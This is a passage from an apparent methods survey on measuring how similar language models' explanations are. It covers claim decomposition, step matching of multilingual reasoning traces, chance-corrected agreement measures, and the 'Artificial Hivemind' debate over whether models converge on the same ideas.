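Most researchers have a language model split the text into atomic claims, meaning claims too simple to split further. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) notes that the definition of "atomic" has long been contentious. It proposes that an atomic claim states one minimal fact, either a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. The claim should also be unambiguous, verifiable, and understandable out of context. For example, "the skin cools more" is unclear out of context because it leaves out the comparison, so the model should write "the skin cools more on the metal spoon than on the wooden one."

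*CREDENCE* (2026) adds that the list as a whole should cover the original sentence, mention every entity in it and contain no claims that paraphrase one another. The rule against paraphrases matters for reasoning traces, which often repeat themselves. Suppose a trace makes A's three claims but states the one about temperature four times. Compared with an explanation that makes only the other two claims, the trace's precision is 2/3 if the list drops the repeats and 2/6 if it keeps them.

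The size of the claims can change a score just as much. If A and C are each split into two claims, one about heat flow and its effect on the skin and one about the temperature of the spoons, they match on one of two and F1 is 0.5. With three claims each, F1 is 0.67. A finer split could use separate claims for whether metal carries heat away, how fast it does so, and the temperature of each spoon. A and C would then match on four claims out of five, for an F1 of 0.8. The same reversal lowers the score less as the number of claims grows.

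Large claims create a different problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) examined errors in checking claims against evidence and found that a model tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. A matcher that makes the same error might accept "slower, so the skin cools more" as a match for "faster, so the skin cools more", which would give A and C a perfect score.

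Any claim-level score therefore depends on the splitting method, as *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) argues about a metric of factual accuracy. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that the choice of method changes fact-checking results without consistently improving them. *CREDENCE* reports that giving different models different splitting prompts created a gap of up to 0.14 in one F1 score, which is about as large as the difference between B and C in the table. A study should split every explanation with the same model and prompt, and its scores are hard to compare with those of a study that used another method.

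Splitting also discards the connections between claims, which is a serious loss for explanations. "Metal carries heat away faster, so the skin cools more" and "The skin cools more, so metal carries heat away faster" yield the same two claims, although the second gets cause and effect backwards. One remedy is to list the connection as a separate claim, such as "The skin cools more because metal carries heat away faster".

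### Length and importance

F1 also depends on how much each model writes. If the shorter explanation has m claims and the longer one has n, and each claim can match only one other, F1 can't exceed 2m/(m + n). For A and a reasoning trace with 40 claims, the maximum is 6/43, or 0.14, even if the trace contains everything in A. A model that writes long explanations will therefore seem to disagree with all the others. Reporting precision and recall separately shows the cause. Dividing F1 by its maximum gives the share of the shorter explanation's claims that have a match. This removes the penalty for length, but a one-claim explanation can then get a perfect score if that claim is obvious.

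Counting claims also treats a passing remark like the main cause, unless the researcher gives the claims different weights. If the claim about heat flow has a weight of 3 and every other claim has a weight of 1, B's F1 rises to 0.89 and C's falls to 0.40. If all the weight is on heat flow, the score becomes a yes-or-no measure of whether the two explanations name the same cause. Researchers should set the weights before they see any scores, since the weights can decide the result.

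### Matching the steps of reasoning traces

Sun and colleagues matched reasoning traces step by step to test whether a model gives the same reasoning when asked the same question in different languages. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and two Qwen3 models. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and SciBench (scientific calculations). The questions were in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, which form 21 language pairs. The researchers prompted the models to number their steps so that a simple program could separate them. They left out pairs with a wrong answer. They also had a language model check the traces and dropped any question with a trace it found faulty.

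The comparison starts with the cosine similarity of single sentences. Cosines are not directly comparable across language pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6 on StrategyQA, unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.157 in one language pair and 0.381 in another. Sun and colleagues therefore rescaled each cosine between a floor and a ceiling:

calibrated similarity = (cosine − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

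replacing results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from answers to different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosines between sentences and their machine translations, with a cap of 0.98. If the ceiling is 0.95, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.56 with a floor of 0.16 and 0.39 with a floor of 0.38.

The program then matches the traces at two levels. To compare two steps, it finds each sentence's best match in the other step, as BERTScore does for tokens, averages the scores for each step, and combines the two averages into an F1. It compares two traces the same way, matching steps instead of sentences, and the result is the structural similarity S. Suppose one trace has three steps, the other has two, and the similarities between their steps are as follows.

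| | Step 1 of second trace | Step 2 of second trace |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 of first trace | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 of first trace | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Step 3 of first trace | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The best match scores for the first trace's steps are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, averaging 0.80. Those for the second trace's steps are 0.9 and 0.8, averaging 0.85. S is the F1 of these averages, about 0.82. Two steps in one trace can match the same step in the other, so combining two steps into one lowers S only slightly.

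S ignores order, which a second score, τ (tau), measures separately. For every two steps in one trace, the program checks whether their matches in the other trace come in the same order, in the opposite order or in the same step. Then

τ = (same order − opposite order) / (same order + opposite order + same step).

In the example, steps 1 and 2 of the first trace both match step 1 of the second, so that pair is tied. The other two pairs of steps keep their order, which gives τ = 2/3. In the other direction τ is 1, so the average is 0.83. The actual calculation divides each step's match among several candidates in proportion to the cube of their similarity, so a close match counts far more than a weak one.

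The third score, H, is simply the cosine between embeddings of the two whole traces. It represents the usual practice of comparing entire responses.

### Testing the three scores on altered traces

To check what affects each score, Sun and colleagues took an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop and compared it with several Chinese versions.

| Chinese version | H | S | τ |
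|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 | −0.964 |
| One step left out | 0.848 | 0.746 | 0.884 |
| General historical claims in place of dates | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| Unrelated trace about corporate governance | 0.346 | 0.035 | 0.495 |

H hardly changes when the steps are reversed or one is missing. S drops sharply when the trace loses its concrete content, and τ turns negative when the order is reversed. But the unrelated trace has a τ of 0.495, which is higher than the average for any combination of model and benchmark in the main study. A step with no real counterpart is still matched to the most similar step available, and these weak matches can fall in order by chance. A high τ therefore means little when S is low.

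A low τ can be misleading too, because the same argument often works in more than one order. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) represents a trace as a graph with an arrow between two steps when one depends on the other. More than one order may fit the same graph. In A, the claim about the skin depends on the claim about heat flow, but the claim about room temperature could go anywhere. Moving it from the end to the beginning lowers τ from 1 to −0.33 without changing the argument. Comparing order only between steps that depend on each other would avoid this, but someone would first have to identify the dependencies.

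### What the multilingual study found

Average H ranged from 0.770 to 0.857 across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while average S ranged from 0.502 to 0.629. This gap alone doesn't prove much, since H is a raw cosine and S is on a calibrated scale from a different encoder. When Sun and colleagues recalculated S for Claude Opus 4.6 with two other encoders, the average gap rose from 0.207 to 0.225 with one and fell to 0.125 with the other.

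The stronger evidence is that between 52.1% and 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter by H were not in the top quarter by S. This figure would be 0% if the two scores ranked pairs identically and about 75% if they were unrelated, so H is a poor guide to which traces match step by step. The result held with the other two encoders, including the one used for H.

Some of this mismatch between H and S appears even when the language stays the same. As a control, the researchers reworded about 100 English questions per benchmark and had GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answer both versions in English. Changing the language did make traces less similar. Two English traces were more alike than an English trace and its foreign-language counterparts on 272 of 337 questions, by 0.090 in S on average. But 41.2% to 60.0% of the English pairs in the top quarter by H were outside the top quarter by S.

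Two of the study's examples show that a low S does not always mean a different explanation. In one, the model was asked in English and Spanish whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow, and it answered no both times. Both traces mention frostbite and slipping, but the English one considers whether thick socks would help and the Spanish one compares sandals with winter boots. S is only 0.338 and τ is 0.009, although most people would probably say the traces give the same main reason.

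The other example is a gas calculation in Hindi and Russian. Both traces work out the original volume, apply Boyle's law, convert the units and round the result. Sun and colleagues attribute the low S of 0.269 to differences in how the traces divide the work into steps. This is very unlikely to be the whole cause, because merging steps in the Aristotle trace lowered S only to 0.723. The encoder may also handle formulas badly.

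High similarity doesn't show that a model is right, either. When asked whether Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages, but the benchmark's answer is yes. In every trace, the model took "European" to mean an EU or pan-European body, and S was 0.756, well above the average for correct answers.

### Human ratings and use between models

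Bilingual volunteers also compared the reasoning in pairs of traces from Claude Opus 4.6. Without seeing any scores, they rated the reasoning in each of 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs as the same, partially different or substantially different. The pairs covered the full range of both H and S, so the selection did not favor either score.

| Rank correlation with human ratings | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
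|---|---|---|
| S | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| τ | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| H | −0.07 | 0.03 |

People's ratings correlated moderately with S and τ, and not at all with H. The raters didn't agree very closely with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 and 0.58), which limits how high any of these correlations could be. On the first set of English–Chinese ratings, S correlated more strongly with people's ratings (0.42) than GPT-5.6 did when given the same instructions (0.24), but the confidence intervals overlap. GPT-5.6 never chose the rating "substantially different".

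The instructions to raters probably helped S predict the ratings, because they defined the labels in terms close to what S and τ measure. "Same" meant having the same key claims and the same logical path, and "partially different" included traces with a missing or merged step. If raters had looked only for the main reason, they might have marked the sandals pair as the same, and S would then have predicted their ratings less well.

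All of these results come from comparing one model's traces with its own traces in another language or for a reworded question. Sun and colleagues did not test the method between different models. Using it that way would require a new floor for each pair of models and a ceiling based on paraphrases, as in the English control, instead of translations. Models may also divide their work into steps differently, which would lower S even if the content were the same. People would have to rate pairs from different models, because a correlation found for Claude Opus 4.6 alone may not hold for those pairs.

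### Sorting explanations into kinds of reason

A researcher can compare two explanations indirectly by assigning each one to a category and comparing the categories. The usual tool is a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and examples. *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* used one to compare 240 explanations of Python code and software requirement classifications, written by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In that study, embeddings often placed different models' explanations close together, but coding them with the codebook showed that the models structured them differently.

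A codebook is useful only if different people apply it the same way. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 34 traces from each of two Qwen models as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined reasoning. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29 for the model trained to reason at length and 0.15 for the other. The annotators had also marked whether each trace contained explicit signs of logic, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. When the researchers derived the categories from these marks, kappa rose to 0.48 for the first model but only to 0.19 for the second.

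Several yes-or-no questions may therefore work better than one overall label, at least for traces with explicit logic. Unreliable coding also makes explanations seem more different than they are. Suppose there are four categories, and a coder chooses the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10%. Two explanations in the same category, coded independently, will get the same label only 52% of the time.

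### Criteria from experts

Experts in a subject can supply the categories. For *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors, astrophysicists and psychologists on seven tasks, such as predicting sepsis, classifying supernovae and rating politeness. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and the experts then removed, added and revised items. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk.

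To score an explanation, GPT-5-mini splits it into atomic claims and removes those that lack support in the input or don't help explain the prediction. It groups the remaining claims by the criterion they relate to and labels each group as a complete, partial or absent match, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. The grouping is necessary because some criteria, such as having at least two symptoms from a list, depend on several claims. Each claim gets the highest value of any group it belongs to, removed claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average over all claims. If one claim about age scores 1, two about vital signs score 0.5 each and one about the patient's manner scores 0, the explanation scores 0.5.

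With a plain prompt, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.867 to 0.916 for recognising emotions but from 0.355 to 0.562 for sepsis. Havaldar and colleagues found mostly weak or insignificant correlations between these scores and the accuracy of the models' answers. They checked the scoring on 35 explanations and through interviews with the experts. GPT-5-mini did the scoring and was also one of the six models scored, but two other evaluators gave similar rankings on a subset of the tasks.

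T-FIX measures how well an explanation fits the experts' list, so two explanations can cite different reasons and get the same score. One that cites only the patient's age and one that cites only blood pressure could both score 1. The direction of a judgement doesn't affect the score either. "At risk because she is 72" and "not at risk because she is 37" both count as complete matches, since both use age correctly.

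The intermediate results are more useful for comparing models. If one explanation relates to the criteria for age, lactate and blood pressure, and another relates to those for age and heart rate, they share one of four criteria, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.25. Readers can also see which criterion they share. However, reasons missing from the experts' list would not count, even if both models gave them.

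### Telling two models apart

A taxonomy can also come from the traces themselves. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had Llama 3.3 70B read two models' traces for the same question, with the models identified only by codenames, and describe how the traces differed. Llama then marked these features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier learned to predict from them which model had written each trace. Whenever the classifier made a mistake, Llama proposed more features, until the list stopped growing or the training reached its limit.

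The researchers applied this to 24,444 traces from 12 open models on mathematics, science and coding questions. Accuracy was 80% to 100% for models that differed substantially in size, origin or specialisation, compared with 50% for guessing. It was generally lower for related models. For AceReason and the DeepSeek model from which Nvidia trained it, accuracy was 65% on one set of mathematics problems but 95% on one set of coding problems.

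Many of the features describe working habits. On one coding benchmark, the classifier told AceReason and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus apart 99% of the time, although they were about equally accurate. Phi-4 used many more steps to check that its answer was in the required format, which has nothing to do with why the answer is correct. In another comparison, a model specialised in coding wrote a Python function for about 20% of the mathematics problems. On a question about the divisors of 284, it used much the same mathematical idea as Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B did the calculation directly.

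Some features concern content, such as applying the wrong scientific theory. Habits can also affect accuracy. When Chen and colleagues edited smaller Qwen models' traces to add helpful features and remove harmful ones, accuracy on a science benchmark rose by 3.3% to 5.7% for three of the four models. But Llama was prompted to list features that separate the two traces, so the list would leave out reasons that both models gave.

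A classifier can tell two models' explanations apart with high accuracy even when the explanations agree completely on content. Suppose two models always name the same cause, but one ends 95% of its explanations with a check of its work and the other does so 5% of the time. A classifier that looks only for the check will identify the right model 95% of the time. A classifier can also fail to separate models that often disagree. If two models each choose between the same two causes at random, with equal probability, no classifier can tell them apart by cause, yet they will name different causes on half of the questions.

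## How much similarity to expect without real agreement

An average similarity of 0.8 between two models' explanations means little without a baseline for how similar two explanations would be simply because they answer the same question. Calibrating an encoder, as Tacheny did, makes 0.8 mean the same thing for every encoder, but it doesn't provide that baseline.

### Krippendorff's alpha for free text

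The usual way to build a baseline into a score is chance correction, which restates observed agreement relative to the agreement expected under the baseline. Krippendorff's alpha, developed for content analysis, is a very general version. Most researchers use it for ratings and categories, but it requires only a distance between two annotations. For explanations, the distance can be 1 minus a similarity score.

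The observed distance Dₒ is the average distance between explanations of the same item. The expected distance Dₑ is the average distance between explanations of different items, which stands in for the distance between unrelated explanations. The score should be 1 when Dₒ is 0, and 0 when Dₒ equals Dₑ. The straight line through those two points is

α = (Dₑ − Dₒ) / Dₑ = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Suppose two models each explain why a metal spoon feels cold and why the sky is blue. Their spoon explanations are 0.20 apart and their sky explanations 0.40 apart, so Dₒ is 0.30. Pairing each spoon explanation with each sky explanation gives four distances, say 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.50, so Dₑ is 0.45. Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.45, or 0.33. It would be negative if explanations of the same question were further apart, on average, than explanations of different ones.

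If s is the similarity, so that D = 1 − s, the formula becomes α = (sₒ − sₑ)/(1 − sₑ). Cohen's kappa and the rescaling in BERTScore have the same form.

The distance has to make sense for explanations of different questions, which rules out some otherwise good metrics. For example, an LLM judge that decides whether two explanations name the same cause will nearly always answer "no" when one is about a spoon and the other about the sky. If "no" counts as a distance of 1, Dₑ is about 1, and alpha is about the share of same-question pairs that match, which is the same result as without the correction.

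### Equal alphas and unequal overlap

Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, tested alpha on seven kinds of data, including translations, ranked lists and boxes drawn around objects in images. They found alpha hard to interpret. Some apparently reliable datasets scored far below 0.667, the lowest acceptable value Krippendorff had suggested for simpler tasks. The best alpha for a dataset ranged from 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the task.

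Krippendorff's alpha compares the average distance between annotations of the same item with the average distance between unrelated annotations, but it doesn't measure how widely the distances spread around those averages. Braylan and colleagues give two hypothetical datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, the two sets of distances hardly overlap. In the other, they overlap so heavily that many pairs of annotations for the same item are no closer than unrelated pairs.

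They propose two alternatives that compare the whole distributions. Sigma (σ) is the share of observed distances that are smaller than nearly all the expected ones:

σ = share of observed distances d for which P(expected distance < d) < 0.05.

KS, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

KS = max over x of [Fₒ(x) − Fₑ(x)],

where Fₒ(x) and Fₑ(x) are the shares of observed and expected distances that are no larger than x. Sigma is 0.26 for the hypothetical dataset with heavy overlap and 0.98 for the other.

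A simpler invented example shows how this happens. The observed distances are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.7 and the expected ones from 0.3 to 0.9. The averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so alpha is 0.33. Only 5% of the expected distances are below 0.33, compared with 38% of the observed ones, so σ is 0.38. KS is 0.33. If the ranges narrow to 0.35–0.45 and 0.55–0.65, the averages and alpha stay the same, but every observed distance is smaller than every expected one, so σ and KS are both 1.

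Alpha can also favour the wrong metric. Braylan and colleagues compared four distances on English translations of Japanese sentences, many written by people not fluent in English. Earlier research led them to expect BERTScore to be the best, followed by GLEU (a version of BLEU for single sentences), BLEU and then Levenshtein distance, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other.

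| Distance | Alpha | KS | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.276 | 0.774 | 0.537 |
| BLEU | 0.182 | 0.853 | 0.579 |
| GLEU | 0.166 | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| BERTScore | 0.453 | 0.909 | 0.895 |

KS and sigma both give the expected order, while alpha puts edit distance above BLEU and GLEU. This is probably because even two good translations share few long word sequences. Their BLEU distance is therefore large, so the ratio Dₒ/Dₑ stays close to 1 even when the two distributions barely overlap.

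Braylan and colleagues recommend KS for choosing a distance and sigma for reporting agreement. They treat sigma as a lower bound on agreement, because it can be low even when raters agree if the distance is coarse or the range of possible answers is small. On simple numerical ratings, for example, unrelated answers are often close together.

These recommendations need some care with explanations, because two explanations of the same question may name different causes. A distance that separates sentences well is probably a good one for translations, since two translations of the same sentence should have the same meaning. But a metric that detected only the topic would separate the questions perfectly, with a KS of 1, and still could not tell a paraphrase of explanation A of the spoon from explanation D, which names a different cause.

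### How a shared question inflates agreement

Calculating the expected distance, Dₑ, from explanations of different questions gives models credit for agreement when they may only have stayed on topic. Those explanations differ in topic, vocabulary and often format, while explanations of the same question share all three whether or not they agree.

In the example above, Dₒ was 0.30 and Dₑ was 0.45, so alpha was 0.33. Suppose that explanations of the same question that give different ideas are 0.33 apart on average. Using that distance as Dₑ lowers alpha to 1 − 0.30/0.33, or 0.09. The average similarity is 0.55 for explanations of different questions, 0.67 for explanations of the same question with different ideas, and 0.70 for the observed explanations. The observed explanations are therefore 0.15 more similar than the usual baseline, and 0.12 of that difference comes from sharing a question.

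The usual baseline also depends on which other questions are in the study. If all of them are about heat, explanations of different questions will be fairly similar. Adding some questions about Roman law would raise Dₑ, and therefore alpha, even if the models' explanations of the heat questions stayed the same.

The stricter baseline takes more work, because someone has to decide which explanations of a question give different ideas. If the labels are too fine, some pairs that share an idea will count as different. The baseline will then be too high, and the models will appear to agree less than they do.

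### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The choice of baseline is central to a dispute about whether language models are becoming too alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that different models converge on the same ideas, and that this could make human thinking more uniform as people rely on the models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, such as requests for a joke, a slogan or a tip for managing a team. They took 100 of these and sampled 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Three volunteers checked each request in a sample, and at least two of the three judged the request open-ended in 89% of cases.

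The main measure was the cosine similarity between embeddings of the responses. Jiang and colleagues report several kinds of evidence:

- **Repetition within a model:** the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.
- **Similarity between models:** average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.
- **Identical wording:** two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared several phrases in a description of iPhone cases.
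- **Mixing of models:** among the 50 most similar responses to a request, an average of about eight of the 25 models appeared.
- **Convergence on ideas:** when all 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, a two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 responses showed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Pairs of responses drawn at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look very high by comparison.

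They also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words that is meant to increase variety. They report that 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. They concluded from this that developers need to address the problem when they train models.

One of their own results suggests that cosine similarity depends only weakly on the range of possible answers. It averaged 0.800 for requests where any of the three volunteers thought more than 20 different answers would be reasonable, and 0.837 for the rest. The gap may be small because the models repeat themselves however open the question is, or because most of the similarity comes from the shared request.

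### The reanalysis

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) tested the baseline on responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. A random pair in the original baseline might be a blurb for an invented religion and an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that any writers, human or model, would produce responses more similar than those random pairs if they stayed on the subject.

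They therefore compared pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They found these pairs in two ways. For each of 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses and assigned each response to one core idea. For all 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the responses by their embeddings, and they took pairs from different clusters.

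| Pairs of responses | Median cosine | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | almost none | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (language model's labels) | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, figures from Jiang and colleagues (min-p) | not given | 81% | 61.2% |

Between a fifth and a third of pairs with different ideas have a cosine similarity above 0.8, so a score that high does not show that two responses share an idea. Cosine similarity still distinguished same-idea from different-idea pairs better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.727. This means a randomly chosen different-idea pair scores higher than a randomly chosen same-idea pair about 27% of the time.

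The choice of baseline has a large effect on chance-corrected agreement (alpha). Jiang and colleagues report average similarities between models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. With different requests as the baseline, alpha for those two values would be about 0.67 and 0.80. With different ideas for the same request as the baseline, it would be about 0.02 and 0.39. These estimates are rough because the baselines are medians and the sets of models and requests differ.

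A single baseline for all requests is also too crude. Across the 15 labeled requests, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81, so a score of 0.75 could be far above the baseline for one request and below it for another.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains. At the 0.8 threshold, Jiang and colleagues' original figure of 61.2% is 1.9 times as high as Schaeffer and colleagues' figure from clusters and 3.1 times as high as their figure from labels. These ratios may not compare like with like, because the 61.2% comes from responses by the same model, while the pairs with different ideas came from a pool of 43 models and mostly combine responses from two different models. Similar phrasing across a single model's responses could account for part of the remaining difference. Jiang and colleagues also say they used the same procedure for the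 61.2% as for their earlier figure of 79%, which counts average similarities rather than single pairs.

The new baseline also has weaknesses. The clusters are circular because they come from the same embeddings as the similarities. For 34 of the 50 requests, the researchers also had to fall back on a method that always makes five clusters, though changing that number to three or eight hardly changed the median. The labels avoid the circularity, but a language model produced them and people did not check them. The two methods are very different but gave nearly the same median, which is reassuring.

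### Counting ideas instead of measuring similarity

The metaphors about time show what one can learn by labelling ideas directly. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 record what each response compared time to. In the 2,150 responses from the original models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. In 750 responses from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. (Some responses offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.)

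These counts contradict the description of two clusters, although the 43 models are not the same set as the 25 in the original plot. They also support the broader claim about this request, because a pool where nine in ten responses use the same metaphor is more uniform than one split between two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not dispute this concentration.

However, time was a favourable example. They tested 12 topics, and the most common idea covered 68% of the labelled responses for time but only about 30% for ambition. Yet the average cosine between responses, calculated from their diversity scores, was about 0.70 for time and 0.69 for ambition. Judged by cosine alone, the two topics would have seemed about equally uniform.

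The two kinds of measure differed in the same way when models were asked for more variety. When the prompt told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings spread over about three times as many directions. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did become less common, so the prompt had some effect on content. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as evidence against the conclusion that only training can help. They add that an earlier analysis had found no sign that min-p increases diversity, so min-p's failure here is weak evidence about other methods.

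Correcting for chance is misleading when the concern is that everyone gets the same idea. Suppose every model independently picks a river 90% of the time. Any two models will then both pick it 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa would be 0 because chance alone predicts this much agreement, even though people using different models would keep reading about rivers. Kappa is useful for checking whether two models match more often than the popularity of each idea predicts, but it does not show whether some ideas are too popular.

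### What the dispute leaves open

Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests. The river is an old human metaphor for time, which Schaeffer and colleagues trace to Heraclitus. If nine people in ten would also write about a river, the models are only reproducing a human habit. The researchers did collect some answers to three requests from crowd workers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

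Some of the 0.70 may also come from a writing style that models share. Two responses by the same model to different requests were about as similar as two by different models (0.111 against 0.109), so style alone adds almost nothing when the topics differ. It might still add something when the topic is the same, but measuring how much would require human answers.

The count of models among the 50 most similar responses also lacks a proper baseline. If the models' responses never overlapped, all 50 could come from one model. If the 50 were drawn at random from the 1,250 responses, each of the 25 models would have a probability of about 0.125 of being missing, so about 21.9 models would appear on average (25 × 0.875). The observed count of eight lies between these extremes, but nobody knows what count a varied group of writers would produce.

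Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may miss some of the variation between responses. They also say they have not established what causes the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues say they have not settled whether the Hivemind is real.

### People and repeated runs as baselines

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) provide a human comparison, though for different requests. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, usually with at least three human answers each, from OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. They sampled 50 answers to each from 23 open-weight models and measured cosine similarity with the same encoder as Jiang and colleagues.

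| Two answers to the same request | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

The fair comparison is between different models and different people, and the models' answers were more similar by 0.093. This held in 12 of the 13 languages, the exception being Basque, where the human answers were more similar. The same-model figure is harder to compare with the human one because it compares repeated answers from one model, not answers from several people. Davey and colleagues justify the comparison because, in practice, many people consult the same model but hear from many different humans.

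Repeated runs are more useful as an upper reference point, similar to the ceiling that Sun and colleagues used to calibrate their scores for reasoning traces. The score for two different models, 0.750, is about 46% of the way from the human figure to the same-model figure. This comparison is easier to interpret than the raw score, but it doesn't measure how often the models shared an idea.

Length could explain some of the difference from people. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and a longer answer has room for more of the obvious points. Davey and colleagues checked this for answers from the same model by cutting every text to 500 characters, and the excess similarity over people hardly changed under either of the two measures they tried. They also found an excess in every language with two other encoders and with a measure of shared character sequences.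 They did not repeat these checks for answers from different models, where the excess is less than half as large. The length check was also imperfect, because the cut left most human answers complete but kept only the openings of the models' answers.

Low similarity can come from incoherent writing rather than varied ideas. Only eight of the 253 pairs of models were less similar to each other than people were, and all eight included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherently in languages other than English. Someone should read a sample of answers before taking a low score as evidence of diversity.

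In the reanalysis, model responses with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.70. That is higher than the average of 0.657 for two people answering the same request, even though some of those people must have had the same idea. This may be because models share a style that makes their responses more similar whatever they say, but the two studies also used different requests, lengths and languages, which could explain the difference.

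### Picking out the other model's explanation

Another approach is to test whether one model's explanation of an item can be used to pick out another model's explanation of the same item from a larger collection. This does not require choosing an expected similarity. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not matter whether an encoder's cosines range from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.7 to 0.9.

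In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) used this test on five configurations of consumer chatbots: Claude Opus at two levels of effort, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Flash and Mistral. Twice a day for 30 days, each one scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms, and explained each score in a comment of about 11 words.

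For each action, Vasilyev averaged one chatbot's 30 comments from one of the two daily runs into a single query. The program then ranked all 1,200 of another chatbot's comments from the other run by their similarity to the query. The 30 correct comments, those about the same action, should have come first. Average precision measures how close the ranking came to this. For each correct comment, one calculates the share of comments ranked up to and including it that are correct, and then averages these shares. If there were three correct comments and they came first, second and fourth, the shares would be 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision would be 0.92.

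| Comments in the ranking | Actions | Reforms |
|---|---|---|
| From a different chatbot | 0.80–0.84 | 0.74–0.80 |
| Random order | 0.025 | 0.067 |

Average precision was between 0.92 and 0.95 across four similarity measures, one based on shared words and three on embeddings, when the ranked comments came from the same chatbot's other run. Different chatbots' comments on an item were almost as easy to recognise as a chatbot's own. The two Opus settings were nearly interchangeable, and results were weakest when Opus at its higher setting was paired with Mistral or Gemini.

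This test has an exact chance level and a natural upper reference point, but it shares the main fault of the usual baseline for alpha. All the wrong comments are about other items, so naming the subject may be enough to find the right ones. Vasilyev notes that topic words account for part of the success. The results for the reforms are consistent with this, since matching by shared words picked out the right comments better (0.80) than matching by embeddings (0.74 to 0.77). This is perhaps because comments on different reforms used similar arguments about growth and institutions but kept the specific terms of each reform.

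The comments could match even when the chatbots disagreed. When two configurations scored the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs in about 4% of cases. One comment might say that a tariff protected jobs and the other that it destroyed them, but both would still be easy to recognise as comments about the tariff.

A stricter version would rank only explanations that answer the same question. If explanation A of the spoon is the query and B, C and D are the candidates, a metric should put B first, because only B gives the same cause as A. A random order would put B first a third of the time. Jaccard overlap puts C first, then D, then B. This version tests for shared ideas rather than a shared topic, but people must first decide which explanations share an idea.

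## How people judge whether two explanations share an idea

To test whether a metric detects shared ideas, researchers need explanations that people have already compared. People can rate on a scale how similar two explanations are, decide yes or no whether they match, or pick the odd one out of three, which identifies the two most alike.

### Ratings, verdicts and comparisons

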